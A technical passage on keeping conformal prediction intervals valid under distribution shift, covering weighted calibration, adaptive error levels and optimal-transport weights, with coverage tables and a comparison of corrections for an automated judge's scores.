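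Barber and colleagues suggest weights that shrink by a constant factor ρ with each step back in time. If the residual distribution moves by a total-variation distance of 0.0001 with each new label, the bound on coverage loss is 10 percentage points with 1,000 equally weighted labels. With ρ = 0.99, the bound drops to about 2 points, but the effective sample size falls to about 199. At a 90% target, ρ must be above 0.9; otherwise the weights never add up to 9 and every interval covers the whole scale.

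The result also covers full conformal prediction with fitting methods that depend on the order of the data, if the procedure first swaps the new query with a randomly chosen point. With unequal weights, it picks position i with probability w̃ᵢ, so the swap usually involves a recent point and changes the fit little. Split conformal prediction doesn't need this step, because its model is already fixed.

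### Adjusting the level after each label

Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès took a different approach in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021). Their method makes no attempt to model the shift. It watches whether the intervals contain the labels and changes the error level accordingly. After the t-th label arrives, the level for the next interval is

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

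where errₜ is 1 if the interval missed the label and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the level by 0.009, which widens the next interval, and a hit raises it by 0.001. The level stays steady on average only if there are nine hits for every miss.

The long-run guarantee follows from adding up the updates:

(err₁ + … + err_T)/T − α = (α₁ − α_T₊₁)/(γT).

If the level falls to zero, the interval becomes the whole scale, which can't miss, so the level rises again. If it reaches 1, the interval is empty and must miss, so the level falls. The level therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ, and the average error rate differs from α by at most (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(γT). This bound requires no assumption about the data, so it holds even if the judge, the users and the raters change at once.

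The shortfall in coverage has a tighter limit, (α₁ + γ)/(γT). With a starting level of 0.1 and γ = 0.01, coverage over the first 1,000 labelled texts is at least 88.9%.

This guarantee applies to average coverage over time, not to any particular interval. After a sudden shift, coverage stays low until enough misses have accumulated. In the example with easy and hard prompts, the level must fall from 0.10 to about 0.04, and closing half that gap takes roughly 37 labels with γ = 0.01. If people rate one text in 50, collecting those labels takes about 1,850 texts.

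A larger step size γ speeds up the adjustment but makes the interval widths vary more. Even without a shift, the level fluctuates around 0.10, with a standard deviation of about 0.02 for γ = 0.01 and 0.05 for γ = 0.05.

The method also needs ratings promptly, since with a month's delay the level responds to last month's errors. As with coverage monitoring, the rated texts must be a random sample.

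### Learning weights from unlabelled scores

Correia and Louizos use unlabelled data differently. A classifier can compute the nonconformity score of every possible label for a new input, and one of these is the true label's score. The unknown distribution of true scores therefore lies between the distribution of the smallest scores and that of the largest. They use these two distributions to derive an upper limit on the coverage lost, averaged over all values of α, and choose calibration weights that minimize it.

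The limit uses optimal transport distances, which measure how far probability must move to turn one distribution into another. A second variant replaces the smallest and largest scores with the scores of labels drawn from the model's own probabilities and of labels drawn uniformly at random. The true distribution usually lies between these as well, but this isn't guaranteed.

In the image experiments described earlier, the method also used 300 unlabelled images from after the shift. The table gives coverage for a 90% target, with the average number of labels per set in brackets. The method in the last row calibrates on labelled images from after the shift, which the other methods do not have.

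| Method | iWildCam | ImageNet, light corruption | ImageNet, severe corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 79.6% (24.4) | 78.7% (2.7) | 29.8% (3.3) |
| Estimated likelihood ratios | 80.3% (25.8) | 84.0% (5.3) | 48.2% (29.4) |
| Transport, smallest and largest scores | 85.2% (37.5) | 92.7% (17.8) | 74.7% (151.4) |
| Transport, model and random labels | 88.2% (46.2) | 94.8% (29.4) | 84.0% (265.5) |
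| Labels from after the shift | 90.0% (51.6) | 89.8% (10.7) | 89.7% (338.6) |

The transport weights recovered much more coverage than the estimated likelihood ratios, although under light corruption they made the sets larger than necessary. Under severe corruption, even calibration on the right labels produced sets containing about a third of the 1,000 possible labels, because the classifier had become inaccurate and no change to the calibration could fix that.

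Minimizing the limit doesn't guarantee 90% coverage, because the limit may still be large and applies to an average over all levels. Correia and Louizos also warn that the weights can do harm when there is little or no shift, so they advise testing for a shift first.

For a judge, the approach looks less promising. If the output score is 3.8, the smallest possible residual is 0.13 and the largest is 2.8, however people rate the text. These limits are a poor measure of the judge's accuracy. The second variant depends on the judge's own probabilities, which are often overconfident. Correia and Louizos tested regression only on synthetic data. They divided the labels into 50 bins, and coverage was slightly above the target.

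### Comparing the corrections

In the example with easy and hard prompts, every method that restores 90% coverage with a single threshold must set it at about 1.52 points, because the shift determines how wide the intervals must be. The methods differ in what information they need to find that threshold, and in whether they can find it when the raters have changed as well.

| Correction | What the developer needs | Guarantee | Cost in width | Changed human standards |
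|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood-ratio weights | The exact ratio | 1 − α on average | Whole scale for queries with very large weights | Not covered |
| Domain-Shift-Aware method | A batch of new prompts | 1 − α minus an unknown loss | Modest in tests; whole scale if few labels are relevant | No correction |
| Weights fixed in advance | A rough idea of which labels are still relevant | 1 − α minus an unknown loss | Grows as the weights shrink | Partly corrected |
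| Adaptive level | Prompt labels for a random sample | 1 − α over the long run | Varies over time | Corrected after a delay |
| Transport weights | Unlabelled queries and scores for all labels | None for the chosen level | From too narrow to nearly three times the necessary set size in tests | No correction |

A developer can also combine weighting with the adaptive method. The adaptive method's long-run guarantee requires only that the interval be the whole scale at miscoverage level zero and empty at level one, so it also holds for weighted intervals. The developer can then adjust the weights for a new mix of prompts before new ratings arrive, while the adaptive level corrects for errors in the weights and changes in the raters.
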